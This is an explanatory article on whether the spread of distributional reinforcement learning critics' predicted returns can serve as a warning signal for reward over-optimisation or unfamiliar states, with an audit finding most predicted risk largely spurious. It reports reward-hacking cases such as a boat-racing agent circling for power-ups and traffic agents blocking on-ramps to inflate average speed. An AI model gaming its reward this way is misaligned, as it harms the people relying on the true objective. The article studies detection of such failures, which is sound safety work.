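# Can the spread of learned return distributions warn of reward over-optimisation or unfamiliar states?

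## Return distributions, spread and the two failures to be detected

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent is in some state, such as the last few frames of a video game. It picks an action and receives a number, the reward, along with a new state. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy, and may involve chance.

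The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10 with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99. Returns from the same starting point can differ because the environment and the policy may both be random. The value, written Q(s,a), is the average return from state s after action a under a given policy. An ordinary agent trains a neural network, called the critic, to predict only this average.

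Distributional reinforcement learning trains the critic to predict the whole probability distribution of the return. The mathematics goes back to the 1970s, but the modern form dates from *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017), which applied it in an agent that beat comparable agents of the time at Atari video games. That agent still chose actions by their mean predicted return, but other people have used the rest of the distribution. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) lists users who plot the predicted distributions to interpret an agent, set risk thresholds on them, or monitor them as a safety signal in applications such as autonomous driving.

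That last use depends on the distribution's width, or spread, increasing when the agent is exploiting a flaw in its reward or is in situations unlike those it was trained on. Few experiments test the spread directly against either failure, and most of those are small.

### What a distributional critic learns

Critics of both kinds rest on a bookkeeping identity named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of an action now equals the average reward it brings plus the discounted average value of whatever comes next:

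Q(s,a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here E means "the average of", R is the immediate reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Remove the averages and the same identity holds for the random return itself, which Bellemare and colleagues write as Z:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(s′,a′)

The sign =ᴰ means "has the same probability distribution as". This equation, called the distributional Bellman equation, requires the critic's predictions to be consistent from one step to the next. The distribution the critic predicts now should match the one obtained by taking its prediction for the next state, shrinking it by γ, shifting it by the reward, and mixing over all the next states and actions that might occur.

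For example, suppose an action always gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state from which the return is either 0 or 10, with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the return from the action is either 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 or 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. An ordinary critic learns the mean, 5.5, which never occurs as a return, while a distributional critic should learn two spikes, at 1 and at 10.

Because the true return distribution is unknown, the network learns partly from its own predictions. After each step, the training program takes the network's prediction for the next state, discounts it, adds the reward received, and uses the result as the target for the current state. This is called a bootstrapped target, and Bellemare and colleagues borrow a phrase from the field's standard textbook to describe the process as a way to "learn a guess from a guess". They prove that, for a fixed policy and exact calculation,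 repeating the update leads to the true return distribution. If the agent instead keeps switching to whichever action looks best, the mean still converges to the right answer, but the shape of the distribution may not. This is a reason to interpret the spread cautiously, separate from the other ways in which training distorts it.

### Three ways to represent a distribution

A network has finitely many outputs, so it has to represent the return distribution with finitely many numbers. Categorical and quantile representations remain the dominant practical choices according to *Quotient-Categorical Representations for Bellman-Compatible Average-Reward Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and three methods cover most of the experiments.

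C51, the method of Bellemare and colleagues, fixes a list of 51 possible returns and learns a probability for each. In their Atari experiments, the list ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. Bootstrapped targets rarely match a listed value exactly, so the algorithm splits each target's probability between the two nearest values. For example, it assigns three quarters of the probability of a 3.3 return to 3.2 and one quarter to 3.6. This split preserves the mean but adds a little artificial spread to a certain outcome. The algorithm moves any target beyond the ends of the list to the nearest end.

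The learned distributions can be informative. At one moment in the shooting game Space Invaders, three of the actions fired the laser too early, which eventually lost the game. C51 gave those actions, but not the safe ones, a substantial probability of a return of zero.

The fixed range causes less trouble in Atari than elsewhere, because the standard set-up clips every reward to between −1 and 1, as *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In *Flow Models for Unbounded and Geometry-Aware Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Alami C., Kaddah and colleagues (2025) consider it a serious limitation for tasks like simulated running, where reward can accumulate indefinitely. The fixed range also limits how far the spread can rise as a warning. On a range from −10 to 10, the standard deviation cannot exceed 10, however strange the state.

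*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduces QR-DQN, which instead fixes the probabilities and has the network learn the returns. The network's outputs are quantiles. The quantile at level 0.9 is the return that nine in ten attempts do not exceed. With four outputs, each represents a quarter of the probability, and training moves them towards the quantiles at levels 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. For the action that returns 1 or 10, the correct outputs are 1, 1, 10 and 10.

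The training rule deliberately weights upward and downward corrections differently. For an output at level τ, a sampled target above the current estimate raises it with weight τ, and a target below lowers it with weight 1 − τ. At level 0.9, an upward correction therefore counts nine times as much as a downward one, and the two balance only when nine in ten targets lie below the estimate. The rule requires no preset range of returns. However, the outputs can be in the wrong order, with the estimate for level 0.6 below the one for level 0.5, which Alami C. and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of quantile methods.

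*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the implicit quantile network (IQN), which also drops the fixed list of levels and takes the level τ as an input. Given a state and τ = 0.3, the network estimates the return at level 0.3 for each action. Feeding in levels drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1 produces any number of random returns from the predicted distribution. An agent can also draw only low levels and choose its actions by the bad outcomes alone, which makes it cautious.

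### Measuring the spread

Several statistics can measure a distribution's width. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root, which is in the same units as the return. The interquartile range is the gap between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, which span the middle half of the outcomes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over a given fraction of outcomes at the low end, such as the worst 25% or 5%.

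Prasad's test environment includes a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The gamble gives 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability, where g can be as large as 2. Suppose g = 2 and the episode ends after one step, so the return equals the reward. The third row of the table shows an invented action with the same mean, added because the measures give conflicting results for it.

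| Action | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | CVaR, worst 25% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamble: 2.5 or −1.5, evenly | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Rare disaster: 1 with probability 0.95, −9 with probability 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 2.18 | 0 | −1 | −9 |

An ordinary critic would score all three actions the same. Every measure separates the safe action from the gamble, but the interquartile range is the same for the safe action and the one with a rare disaster, because the disaster lies outside the middle half of outcomes. A result found with one measure therefore may not hold for another. CVaR also differs from the other three measures because it is a level rather than a width. Adding 10 to every return for an action raises its CVaR by 10 but leaves the spread unchanged. An alarm that watches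 for a falling CVaR will therefore go off when the mean falls, even if the width stays the same.

### Chance and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain for two quite different reasons.

Outcome (aleatoric) uncertainty is variation in the return due to chance. The gamble's coin is the simplest case, since even after a million tosses the next one is just as unpredictable. Bellemare and colleagues found a subtler case in the video game Pong, where the exact timing of a reward depends on internal registers that the agent cannot observe. Over five consecutive frames, their critic predicted two separate peaks, one for the reward still to come and one for the reward already past. More training on the same screens would not merge the peaks.

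Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from having too little relevant data. For example, the return behind a door the agent has never opened might always be exactly 3. No chance is involved, so the true return distribution is a single spike, but until the agent has opened the door once, it has no good grounds for putting the spike at 3 rather than 0 or 50.

The true return distribution reflects only uncertainty about outcomes. The papers that introduced C51, QR-DQN and IQN all make this point. Dabney and colleagues write that the distribution "is not designed to capture the uncertainty in the estimate" of the value. A perfect distributional critic would therefore correctly predict zero spread behind the unopened door.

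Real critics are not perfect, and their spread is not purely chance either. Bellemare (2023), in the lecture *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, names five origins of non-trivial return distributions: noise in the agent's actuators, the dynamics of the environment, limited sensors, approximation by the network, and a policy that changes during training. At least the last two belong to the learner and not to the world. Prasad, citing earlier work, describes the spread of a quantile network as a mixture of outcome and model uncertainty. That mixture is what gives the idea of a warning some initial plausibility, and also what makes it shaky. If the spread does rise in an unfamiliar state, it rises as a by-product of imperfect training, since nothing in the distributional Bellman equation requires it to. (Researchers who want model uncertainty on purpose usually train several networks and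 measure how far they disagree.)

### Exploiting a flawed reward

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they train agents on a proxy reward. It replaces the true reward, which would measure what they care about but is usually unavailable during training. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward but a low true reward. In a much-cited example, an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups and never followed the track.

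*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way. Suppose a robot can clean three rooms, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. The paper proves that, if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards is constant. This standard is very strict, and a hackable proxy may still be harmless in practice. But designers can't expect to rule out hacking by slightly improving the proxy, which is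 a large part of why detection is attractive.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured a case of reward over-optimisation in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among many simulated human drivers. The true reward is negative total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The proxy is sensible under human-like driving, since faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. But agents trained on the proxy learned to block the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic then flowed freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramp waited forever. The true reward fell to about −57,400, against −2,280 for the human-like driving policy and −930 for agents trained directly on commute time.

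In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define reward over-optimisation as the regime during training in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. The best-known measurements come from language models, where the proxy is usually a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to score an agent's outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its verdicts. As optimisation against these proxies moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell.

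Laidlaw and colleagues use the term hacking only once the true reward drops below that of a reference policy, such as human-like driving. A run whose true reward has passed its peak but is still above that reference is over-optimised but not hacked in their sense, and an early warning would ideally come at this stage. In either case, the critic is trained only on the proxy reward, so the return distribution it predicts is that of the proxy return.

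### Meeting an unfamiliar state

An out-of-distribution state is one unlike those in training, or one that the agent reaches under changed dynamics. ("Distribution" here means the range of states the agent has trained on, not the distribution of returns.) In an invented example, designers give a traffic controller the right reward, commute time, but train it only on dry roads. One morning the roads are icy, and cars need three times the distance to stop. The reward is still right, but the critic's prediction fails because it extrapolates from dry roads, where the same gaps and speeds led to different outcomes.

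The two failures often occur together. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that optimising a proxy tends to drive an agent into states that are rare under the reference policy, where the proxy no longer correlates with the true reward. For example, an agent may stop a car indefinitely on an on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. In their diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step to save money led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

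An exploit can, however, involve states that are rare for human drivers but thoroughly familiar to the critic. An agent that discovers ramp-blocking halfway through training will spend the other half practising it, and its critic will train on those states. A detector of unfamiliar states might therefore flag the exploit when the agent first discovers it, then stop flagging it as the behaviour becomes routine.

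### What a usable warning must do

A signal that warns of unfamiliar states has to rise when data are missing, while one that warns of exploits has to rise when the reward is wrong, even if data about the proxy are plentiful. A signal could easily do one without the other, so each needs its own test.

The spread also has to stay low in ordinary cases, including risky ones. A state that offers only the gamble from the table has a standard deviation of 2 even when nothing is wrong. Because trouble is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If one step in a thousand is abnormal, and an alarm catches every abnormal step but also goes off on 1% of normal ones, about ten alarms in eleven are false.

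The spread must add information beyond the predicted mean, which the operator already has. This is the easiest requirement to overlook. The two can move together simply because the scale of returns changes. For example, multiplying every reward by ten makes both the mean and the standard deviation ten times larger. If an agent finds a richer source of proxy reward, its spread might rise only because all its returns have grown, and a plot of the mean would have been just as useful. A fair test compares normal and abnormal states with similar predicted means and checks whether the spread still distinguishes them.

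## How training produces the spread

The distributional Bellman equation determines the spread of a return distribution as well as its mean. A critic that satisfied the equation exactly in every state would have the right spread everywhere. Training only approximates this, and several parts of the procedure add or remove spread for reasons unrelated to randomness in the environment.

### The variance recursion

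V(s,a) is the variance of the return R + γZ′ from taking action a in state s, where Z′ is the return from the next state and action. Multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ², so if R and Z′ are independent, V(s,a) = Var[R] + γ² Var[Z′].

Z′ can vary because the agent may land in next states with different average returns, and also because the return from any one of those states may be random. The law of total variance, a standard identity, separates the two: Var[Z′] = E[V(s′,a′)] + Var[Q(s′,a′)]. Substituting this gives the recursion:

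V(s,a) = Var[R] + γ² E[V(s′,a′)] + γ² Var[Q(s′,a′)]

The variance of the return is the variance of the immediate reward plus two terms, each multiplied by γ². The first is the average variance of the return from the next state, and the second is the variance in value across the possible next states. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, derives this formula and credits the version for deterministic rewards to Sobel (1982).

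The derivation assumes that, given the current state and action, the immediate reward is independent of what follows. Bellemare and colleagues make the same assumption for the distributional Bellman equation. The assumption fails when the reward depends on where the agent lands. Suppose γ = 0.5 and a fair coin flip determines whether the agent receives 1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and 2 at the next step. The return is 1 either way, so its variance is zero. But the recursion gives 0.25 for the immediate reward plus 0.25 for the branching, a total of 0.5, because it doesn't account for the two cancelling.

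*Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) gives a version without this problem. It uses the temporal-difference error δ = R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), which measures how much better one step turned out than predicted. For the ordinary return, the variance equals the average of δ² plus γ² times the average variance at the next state. In the coin example, δ is zero for both sides of the coin, so the variance is correctly zero.

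The factor γ² makes distant risk look small. Suppose a fair coin, tossed ten steps from now, gives a reward of +1 or −1, and nothing else is random. With γ = 0.9, the variance of the return today is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the standard deviation is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An alarm set to go off at a standard deviation of 0.5 would not go off until the toss was six steps away. With γ = 0.99, the standard deviation at ten steps would be about 0.90, and the same alarm would already have gone off.

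A random event with lasting consequences adds much more to the spread than repeated small gambles do. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a fair coin is tossed at every step, starting with the next one, to set that step's reward at +1 or −1. The standard deviation of the return is about 2.1. If a single toss instead sets all those rewards at +1 or all of them at −1, the standard deviation is 9. After that toss, the spread drops to zero, even if the agent will now lose 1 at every step forever. A low spread means that little is left to chance, which is also true when a very bad outcome is certain.

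### One quantile update

Following one update by hand helps show how a critic reaches the target that the recursion describes. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, study the simplest version, in which a table rather than a neural network stores separate quantile outputs for each state.

The action in the earlier example gives a reward of 1 and leads to a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Suppose the critic's four outputs for this action all start at 5, while its outputs for the next state are already correct at 0, 0, 10 and 10. When the agent takes the action, the sampled reward and the next state's outputs give four bootstrapped targets, which are 1, 1, 10 and 10 with γ = 0.9.

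The quantile loss then compares each output with each target, using the weights τ and 1 − τ from the QR-DQN training rule. A gradient descent step with learning rate α shifts each output by α(τ − p), where τ is the output's level and p is the share of targets below it. With α = 0.1, the outputs change as follows.

| Level τ | Old output | Share of targets below | Shift | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
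| 0.125 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.0375 | 4.9625 |
| 0.375 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.0125 | 4.9875 |
| 0.625 | 5 | 0.5 | +0.0125 | 5.0125 |
| 0.875 | 5 | 0.5 | +0.0375 | 5.0375 |

The outputs have started to move apart, and further updates bring them to 1, 1, 10 and 10. The lowest output takes 107 updates to get there, and the one at level 0.625 takes 400. Until then the spread is too small, only because the outputs started together. If they had started far apart, the spread would have been too large.

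The update depends only on whether each target falls above or below the output, as Rowland and colleagues point out. If the two upper targets were 1,000 instead of 10, the shifts in the table would be the same. In this tabular version, no output moves by more than α in one update, so a single extreme outcome cannot make the spread jump. QR-DQN applies the same idea to a network, where the loss changes shared weights instead of separate table entries.

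### The C51 projection

C51 starts from the same kind of transition. It shifts each listed return z to y = r + γz, where r is the reward received. If y falls between the listed values a and b, then a receives the fraction (b − y)/(b − a) of z's probability and b receives the rest. Training then pushes the predicted probabilities for the current state towards these new probabilities.

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) prove in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that this projection preserves the mean as long as every y lies within the range of the list. When the return y is certain, the projection adds a variance of (y − a)(b − y), or 0.03 in the earlier example of 3.3 between 3.2 and 3.6. With a spacing of 0.4, one split can add at most 0.04.

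This small variance accumulates because the next state's prediction already contains artificial variance from its own updates, and bootstrapping passes it back. In an environment with no randomness, the total can reach 0.04/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.99 this is about 2, for a standard deviation of about 1.4 on a list that runs from −10 to 10. These are upper limits, but C51-style updates also overestimated the variance along a chain of states in an experiment in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

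The same experiment included a naive critic based on expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. Its variance instead collapsed until the prediction was a single spike. All the methods had represented the immediate reward well, and the errors appeared as the updates passed predictions back along the chain. So the choice of algorithm alone can raise or lower the spread.

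### Where quantile learning settles

Quantile critics avoid the fixed list. Rowland and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and a suitably shrinking learning rate, the tabular quantile update converges with probability 1, even if the rewards don't have finite variance. However, it generally doesn't converge to the true return distribution.

A few quantiles carry too little information to be updated exactly. If the agent may land in either of two next states, the 0.125 quantile of the combined returns can depend on parts of the two distributions that the learned quantiles don't capture. *Statistics and Samples* shows that the mean and variance can be updated exactly together, because knowing both for every next state is enough to compute both for the current one. This is not true of the quantiles in QR-DQN or the statistics behind C51. An operator who only wants the variance could therefore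 in principle learn it exactly, while the standard distributional critics, which learn much more, get it slightly wrong.

The error is sometimes large, as in a two-state example from Rowland and colleagues. One state always gives a reward of 2, the other always gives −1, and γ = 0.9. The highest possible return is 20, which would require staying in the good state forever, and this has probability zero. Yet with two outputs per state, the critic puts half the probability on 20. The upper output in the good state ends up using itself as its target, and because 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, it stays there. Bootstrapping then carries the error into the other outputs. With 100 outputs the overall fit is very good, although one output is still at 20. A measure of spread based on the highest and lowest outputs would still be badly off, while the interquartile range would barely be affected.

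More outputs generally help. The average gap between the learned and true quantiles is at most the range of possible returns divided by 2m(1 − γ), where m is the number of outputs. With 200 outputs and rewards between −1 and 1, this bound is 0.5 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, it rises to 50, and possible returns span a range of 200. The actual error may be far smaller, but at commonly used discount factors the bound gives little assurance that the learned spread is accurate.

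Training may also have more than one possible end point. In another of the paper's two-state examples, a region of values satisfies the update equally well, and the outputs move randomly within it. Two equally converged runs in the same environment could therefore finish with different predictions.

### A changing policy, an imperfect network and noisy steps

All of these results assume a fixed policy, whereas most agents improve theirs as they learn. Bellemare and colleagues use a small example to show how this can disturb the spread. One state leads to a second, where the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both choices have a mean of zero, so a slight change in the estimates, or in the rule for breaking ties, can flip the decision. Each flip switches the correct standard deviation for the first state between 0 and 1, while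 the mean stays at zero. A critic that averages equally over targets from both periods would learn a standard deviation of about 0.71, which is wrong for either policy.

A neural network adds errors because it has to fit many states with one set of weights, and the branching part of the recursion can turn these errors into spread. Suppose an action leads to one of two equally likely next states, each with a certain return of 5, but the network predicts a certain 4 for one and a certain 6 for the other. With γ = 0.9, the targets have a standard deviation of 0.9, although the true return never varies. This is one way ignorance can raise the spread, but it requires the errors to differ. If the network predicted 4 for both next states, each prediction would still be off by 1, but the targets would have no spread.

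Sherstan and colleagues limit this leakage for a critic that learns the variance directly. If ε bounds both the squared error of the value estimate at a state and a related covariance, the variance there violates their recursion by at most 3ε. Good value estimates therefore keep the leakage small, but there is no reason to expect them in an unfamiliar state.

The learning rate also matters. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove that with a constant learning rate, the influence of the starting point on the tabular quantile update fades quickly, but the outputs keep fluctuating around their end point within a distance roughly proportional to the square root of the learning rate. Halving the fluctuations therefore requires cutting the learning rate to about a quarter, which slows learning. Using more outputs brings the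 end point closer to the truth but increases the sampling error. With a well-tuned shrinking learning rate, the worst error from sampling scales as √(m/T), where m is the number of outputs and T is the number of updates.

Where the true return is certain, noise of this kind can only add spread. If every target equals 3, the update keeps the high-level outputs slightly above 3 most of the time and the low-level ones slightly below, with a small gap about the size of the learning rate. Prasad names approximation error, bootstrapping, representation artefacts and optimisation noise as possible sources of spurious spread, and found that the pattern of this spread differed between training runs.

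### Better averages without an accurate spread

Distributional agents have done very well on benchmarks, but research on why suggests reasons other than the accuracy of their distributions, so good benchmark results are not strong evidence that the distributions are accurate.

Lyle and colleagues trained pairs of learners on the same experience. One learner predicted only means, and the other predicted categorical distributions like C51's. They prove that the two have identical means after every update when they use tables or some linear models, so agents that choose actions by the mean also behave identically. The two performed exactly alike in a 12-by-12 grid world with the same random seed. The mean-only learner was faster on two simple control tasks with linear models. Only with a neural network did C51 generally beat the mean-only learner. Lyle and colleagues attribute this advantage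 mainly to better learning in the network's early layers, along with C51's way of turning raw outputs into probabilities.

Quantile learning can help even without a network, because its updates don't track the ordinary mean update. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with ordinary learning in nine small environments, using 128 quantiles and 1,000 repetitions. The quantile method estimated the mean more accurately when rewards had heavy tails (fairly common extreme values) and when only the transitions were random. Ordinary learning was far more accurate in the fully deterministic environment. The quantile method has an advantage in the random environments because its updates are limited in size, so extreme targets disturb them less, though they also introduce a small bias.

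*The Benefits of Being Categorical Distributional* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives a third explanation, that C51's loss encourages the agent to explore states where its predicted distribution lags behind the target. Under all of these explanations, the agent can score well without an accurate spread, so a high score is weak evidence that the spread is accurate, even in familiar states.

### States far from the data

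When return distributions are stored in a table, a state that the agent never visits keeps its initial outputs, so its spread is whatever the programmer set at the start. In the online quantile update that Rowland, Munos and colleagues describe, each transition changes only the outputs for the visited state.

Training changes a network's predictions for unvisited states only as a side effect. Sun and colleagues write the training loss as an average over sampled state–action pairs, so a state outside the sample contributes nothing to it. Two networks can therefore have the same loss on all the training data and predict completely different spreads elsewhere.

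Suppose a simple critic predicts an upper and a lower quantile of a car's return, each as a straight-line function of speed, and trains only on speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second. If the gap between the quantiles grows from 2 to 3 over that range, the critic predicts a gap of 5 at 40 metres per second. If the gap shrinks from 3 to 2, the critic predicts a gap of 0 at 40, and at 50 the upper quantile falls below the lower one. If the gap is constant over the training range, the critic predicts the same gap at every speed. In each case the critic extends the trend in outcome uncertainty from the training speeds, without representing how far 40 is from those speeds.

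The outputs of real networks change less predictably, and the spread also depends on the output format. C51 produces its probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates the network's raw outputs and rescales them to add up to 1. If the raw outputs keep growing apart as the state moves away from the data, nearly all the probability ends up on a single listed return. The spread then falls towards zero, which would make the critic's predictions look most certain in the states furthest from the data.

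Bootstrapping can also carry an unconstrained spread back into familiar states, particularly when an agent learns from a fixed data set. If its policy prefers an action that the data set doesn't contain, the target for the previous state comes from a prediction that was never checked against data. An agent that collects its own data can correct the mistake, but only after trying the action.

The spread in an unfamiliar state may therefore widen, narrow or stay the same, and the training objective makes none of these outcomes more likely than the others. Only measurements, such as tests under changed dynamics, can show which happens in a given agent.

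## How well the spread matches real variation in familiar states

Using the spread as a warning requires a reliable baseline from familiar states. If the critic often predicts a wide distribution in familiar states where the outcome is certain, a wide distribution elsewhere is hard to interpret. The most direct check is to restart a simulator from the same state many times, record the returns, and compare them with the predicted distribution.

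*Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, July 2026, revised November 2026) did this for 33 agents. Fifteen used QR-DQN, nine used C51 and nine used IQN. They were divided equally among Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid.

### Comparing the risk of two actions

The audit doesn't measure the width of a distribution directly. It takes the two actions with the highest predicted means in a state and measures whether the critic predicts a risk trade-off, with one action better in bad outcomes and the other better in good ones. The method lines up the quantiles of the two distributions and averages the absolute gaps between them, which gives the Wasserstein distance W₁. Subtracting the difference in means leaves the excess Wasserstein gap:

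excess = W₁ − |difference in means|

The excess is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. The table compares three actions with the gamble that returns 2.5 or −1.5.

| First action | Second action | W₁ | Difference in means | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 2.5 or −1.5, evenly | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always 3 | 2.5 or −1.5, evenly | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5.5 or 1.5, evenly | 2.5 or −1.5, evenly | 3 | 3 | 0 |

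Only the first pair involves a trade-off. Both actions in the last pair have a standard deviation of 2, yet their excess is zero. If a critic predicted that pair when one action always returned 3.5 and the other always returned 0.5, both predicted standard deviations would be badly wrong, but the audit would not detect the false spread. Two actions with certain returns always have an excess of zero, though, so any excess predicted for them reveals false spread.

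### Replaying the futures

For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 different states from ordinary play and ranked them by predicted excess. The audit covered 49 of these states, taken from all parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. The program had saved copies of the simulator at up to 16 visits to each state, and from these copies it ran 2,000 rollouts for each of the two actions. Each rollout began with the forced action, then followed the agent's policy until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed. In these games, objects appear at random, and each step has a 10% chance of a "sticky action", where the game repeats the previous action and ignores the new one.

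The audit refutes a predicted trade-off if the predicted excess is above the 97.5th percentile of the values obtained by repeatedly resampling the rollouts. It confirms a trade-off if the excess measured in the rollouts is larger than sampling noise, which it estimates by comparing two halves of the rollouts for a single action. This noise limit is typically about 0.07, so the audit can miss smaller trade-offs. A prediction can also be neither refuted nor confirmed.

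Refutation in these tests can detect only overstated risk. When a test confirms a trade-off, it shows that the trade-off is real, but not that the critic estimated its size correctly.

Two earlier versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong results because of mistakes that anyone checking a learned spread against rollouts could make. The first copied the simulator's random number generator along with everything else, so every rollout from a copy played out the same way and all the predicted risk looked false. The second used only 200 rollouts and a fixed threshold of 0.05. Two samples of that size from the same distribution have an average excess of about 0.07, so the audit confirmed two thirds of the predictions from noise alone.

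### Trade-offs that mostly do not exist

The table shows how many of the strongest predictions, those in the top 2% of each agent's ranking, the audit refuted.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

Lower in the ranking, the rate was between 5% and 20%, partly because small predictions are hard to refute. The correlation between predicted and real excess was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every combination of algorithm and game. After correction for multiple tests, the audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states.

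Prasad also shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its audited states. The audit refuted 79% of the strongest predictions before shuffling and 81% after, so the agents matched predictions to states no better than chance. This result and the near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because if the real excess is close to zero in almost every state, the predictions have almost no variation to correlate with and shuffling them changes little. Prasad accepts that the lack of confirmed trade-offs is partly due to the games. The refutations don't have this problem, because the critics predicted sizeable trade-offs where the rollouts contained none.

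The clearest failures come from Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to keep a ball in play. In 14 of the 70 top-ranked QR-DQN states, the ball was already lost. All 2,000 futures gave exactly the same return, so the correct spread was zero, but the critics predicted wide distributions with an excess of up to 0.44. An alarm based on the spread could therefore go off when the return is already certain.

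The audit also included two pretrained QR-DQN agents for full-size Atari games. The 14 strongest predictions in Breakout were all false. In Seaquest the audit refuted only two of 14, but the predictions there were tiny, with an average excess of 0.021. Both agents had trained without sticky actions, so their training lacked the main source of randomness in the test. Prasad therefore treats the result as a consistency check, not a replication. New agents trained with sticky actions scored too low for an audit to be informative.

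All the MinAtar states come from ordinary play with the game's own score as the reward, so the audit tests neither unfamiliar states nor reward hacking.

### A control with known risks

An audit might confirm nothing because it cannot detect real risk. Prasad ruled this out with RiskyGrid, the environment that the safe action and the gamble in the table come from. The agent walks down a ten-step corridor and chooses between the two actions at each step. The observation shows the size of each gamble.

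The audit confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states, and the other four had a gamble size of zero. The correlation between predicted and real excess was 0.92. In a version with smaller gambles, between 0.05 and 0.4, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every size, and the correlation was 0.89. So QR-DQN can learn small risks, and the audit can detect them.

Even here the critic understated the risk by half or more. For gambles of 0.4 in the fainter version, the real excess averaged 0.350 and the predicted excess 0.165. For gambles of 0.05, the averages were 0.045 and 0.014. The critic still mostly ranked the states correctly, which might be good enough for an alarm that only compares states with each other, but not for one with a threshold in units of return.

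Unlike MinAtar, RiskyGrid displays the risk directly, lasts only ten steps, and has no difference in means to learn, so comparing the two doesn't show which conditions the critic needs. A small environment alone is probably not enough. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) compared learned distributions with rollouts in a small random grid world. QR-DQN, IQN and a related quantile method all found an optimal policy but modelled the return distribution poorly. The paper recommends against using their distributions for decisions about risk.

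### Where the false spread comes from

Wrong end points in quantile learning can't be the whole explanation, because C51 doesn't use quantiles and fails in the same way. Prasad blames the three algorithms' shared use of bootstrapped targets from a changing policy, which a network can only learn approximately.

The pattern across agents suggests that the cause is in training, not in the games. For Breakout agents using QR-DQN, the audit refuted 81% of the strongest predictions after 500,000 training steps and 83% after 3 million, while the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Four sibling agents, which differed only in random seed, typically reproduced only 3.8% of the original excess when they evaluated the same top-ranked state.

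Ranking makes the problem worse, because the largest of 2,000 noisy predictions tend to be those with the largest errors. An alarm that goes off at the highest readings therefore tends to flag the states whose readings have the largest errors.

The networks can represent better distributions. Prasad trained the QR-DQN critics further on real returns from some of the audited states, and their average Wasserstein error on the other states fell from 2.13 to 1.12. But the share of refuted trade-offs in the other states rose from 25% to 33%. The excess depends on a small difference between two distributions, so it can stay wrong even when both improve.

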